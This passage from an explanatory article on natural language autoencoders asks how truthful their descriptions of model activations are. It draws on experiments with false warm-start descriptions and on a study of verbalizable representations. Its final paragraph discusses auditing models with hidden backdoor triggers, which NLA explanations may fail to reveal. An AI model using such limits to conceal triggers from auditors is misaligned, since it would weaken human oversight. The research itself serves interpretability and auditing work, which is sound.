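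NLAs also seem weak at explaining what a model would have done under different conditions. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and collected its wrong answers. They then tested whether an NLA's description could reveal which of these questions the model would have got right without the hint. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and changes to the method did not help. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs were no better than a plain transcript for predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a bad sign for the parts of explanations that characterise a state, because saying what a state does partly means saying what would happen if it were different. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what would happen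 under other conditions, in which case a more truthful verbaliser wouldn't solve the problem.

### Starting from false descriptions

If reconstruction doesn't reward truth, any truth in an explanation may come largely from the descriptions Claude writes for the warm start. In 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested this by changing those descriptions. They used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 20,000 documents.

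Their first experiments tested harmless additions. They appended the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, and it disappeared from the verbaliser's output within the first 12 per cent of reinforcement learning. They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its descriptions, and after 200 rounds only 0.6 per cent of explanations still mentioned the city. The explanations are short, so words unhelpful to the reconstructor take up space that more useful words could fill.

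False descriptions were much more persistent. The researchers asked Claude to write false statements related to each text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, they had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the verbaliser's claims about 1,000 new texts. They called a claim *plausible* if it was true of the text, since nobody knows for certain what is true of the model's computation.

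| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's descriptions | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the NLA that started from falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though more than 99 per cent of its claims were still false. Training made its claims only slightly more accurate and made the ordinary NLA's claims less accurate.

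The researchers offer two possible explanations. One is that the last word of the text helps the reconstructor more than everything else, and Claude nearly always quoted that word correctly, even when writing falsehoods. An NLA that started from descriptions of only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing's results with Qwen3-8B are consistent with this, since a reconstructor that read only the last 12 words or pieces of words, with no description, reached 0.64. The other possibility is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, as with "beer" and "cheese".

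One safeguard against the second possibility would be to use a reconstructor that was not trained alongside the verbaliser, since it would not have learned that "beer" stands for French wine. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the scores of jointly trained and independent reconstructors, and judges each claim in an explanation separately.

The MATS researchers caution that they tested one small, fairly old model with little data. They also note that Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more truthful, with 64 per cent of its claims about themes plausible, 28 per cent of those about names and 24 per cent of those about details. But its FVE was only 0.61, lower than either NLA's in the table. The comparison is rough because the target models differ, but it fits the other evidence that a high FVE doesn't mean the explanations are true. Anthropic seems not to have replied to the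 experiment directly. The closest thing to a reply is a study that Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom helped develop NLAs, did through Anthropic. They found that identifying the period of a piece of prose and the method behind a mathematical answer got worse with extended training, even as reconstruction kept improving.

The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning selects words that vary with the activation and help to pick it out, but that much of the framing comes from the starting text. In what they call a quick experiment, the MATS researchers also tried a warm start that taught the verbaliser to quote the last 64 words or pieces of words. The trained NLA wrote loose imitations of each text, without commenting on what the model would predict next, and matched the FVE of an ordinary NLA. Anthropic's NLAs likewise keep the style of the descriptions that Claude wrote at the start.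 An explanation that presents an activation as a set of expectations about the next words may be accurate, but its choice of terms depends a lot on the prompt that asked Claude for such expectations.

### Which part of a state can words select?

A model may also use information that it can't easily put into words. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the part of a model's state that it is ready to talk about. They measured how a small change to an activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ and position t affects the model's final state at that position and later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

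J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t.

Combining this average with the model's rule for scoring words gives one direction for each word in its vocabulary. Adding such a direction to an activation makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. *J-space* is the researchers' name for the combinations of a few of these directions, usually at most 25.

The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations, but it had a large effect on the model's reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, its answer was "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the answer changed to "Rugby". They then split the model's broader representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, typically 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside put the new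 concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for an equally large change to the part outside.

The model also used some properties whose names were not in its J-space. When asked to continue a story set in the past, it kept to the past tense, but the word "past" never appeared among the J-space words the researchers read. The word did appear when they asked the model about the time of the events. The method is limited because it assigns directions only to single words or pieces of words, and many concepts need several words.

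An NLA tries to rebuild the whole activation, not just the part in the J-space, and explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, its descriptions revealed facts that the model couldn't readily report when asked. But the FVE doesn't measure how much of the activation the text names. If an explanation quotes a few words in the past tense without mentioning the tense, the reconstructor might still recover the tense from the quotation, but a reader could miss it.

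The layer where researchers apply a verbal method also affects what it can select. In the auditing benchmark, explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned the model's individual biases but not the reward models behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other techniques can detect it. So if an NLA's explanations don't mention a trigger, an auditor has little reason to conclude that the model doesn't have one.
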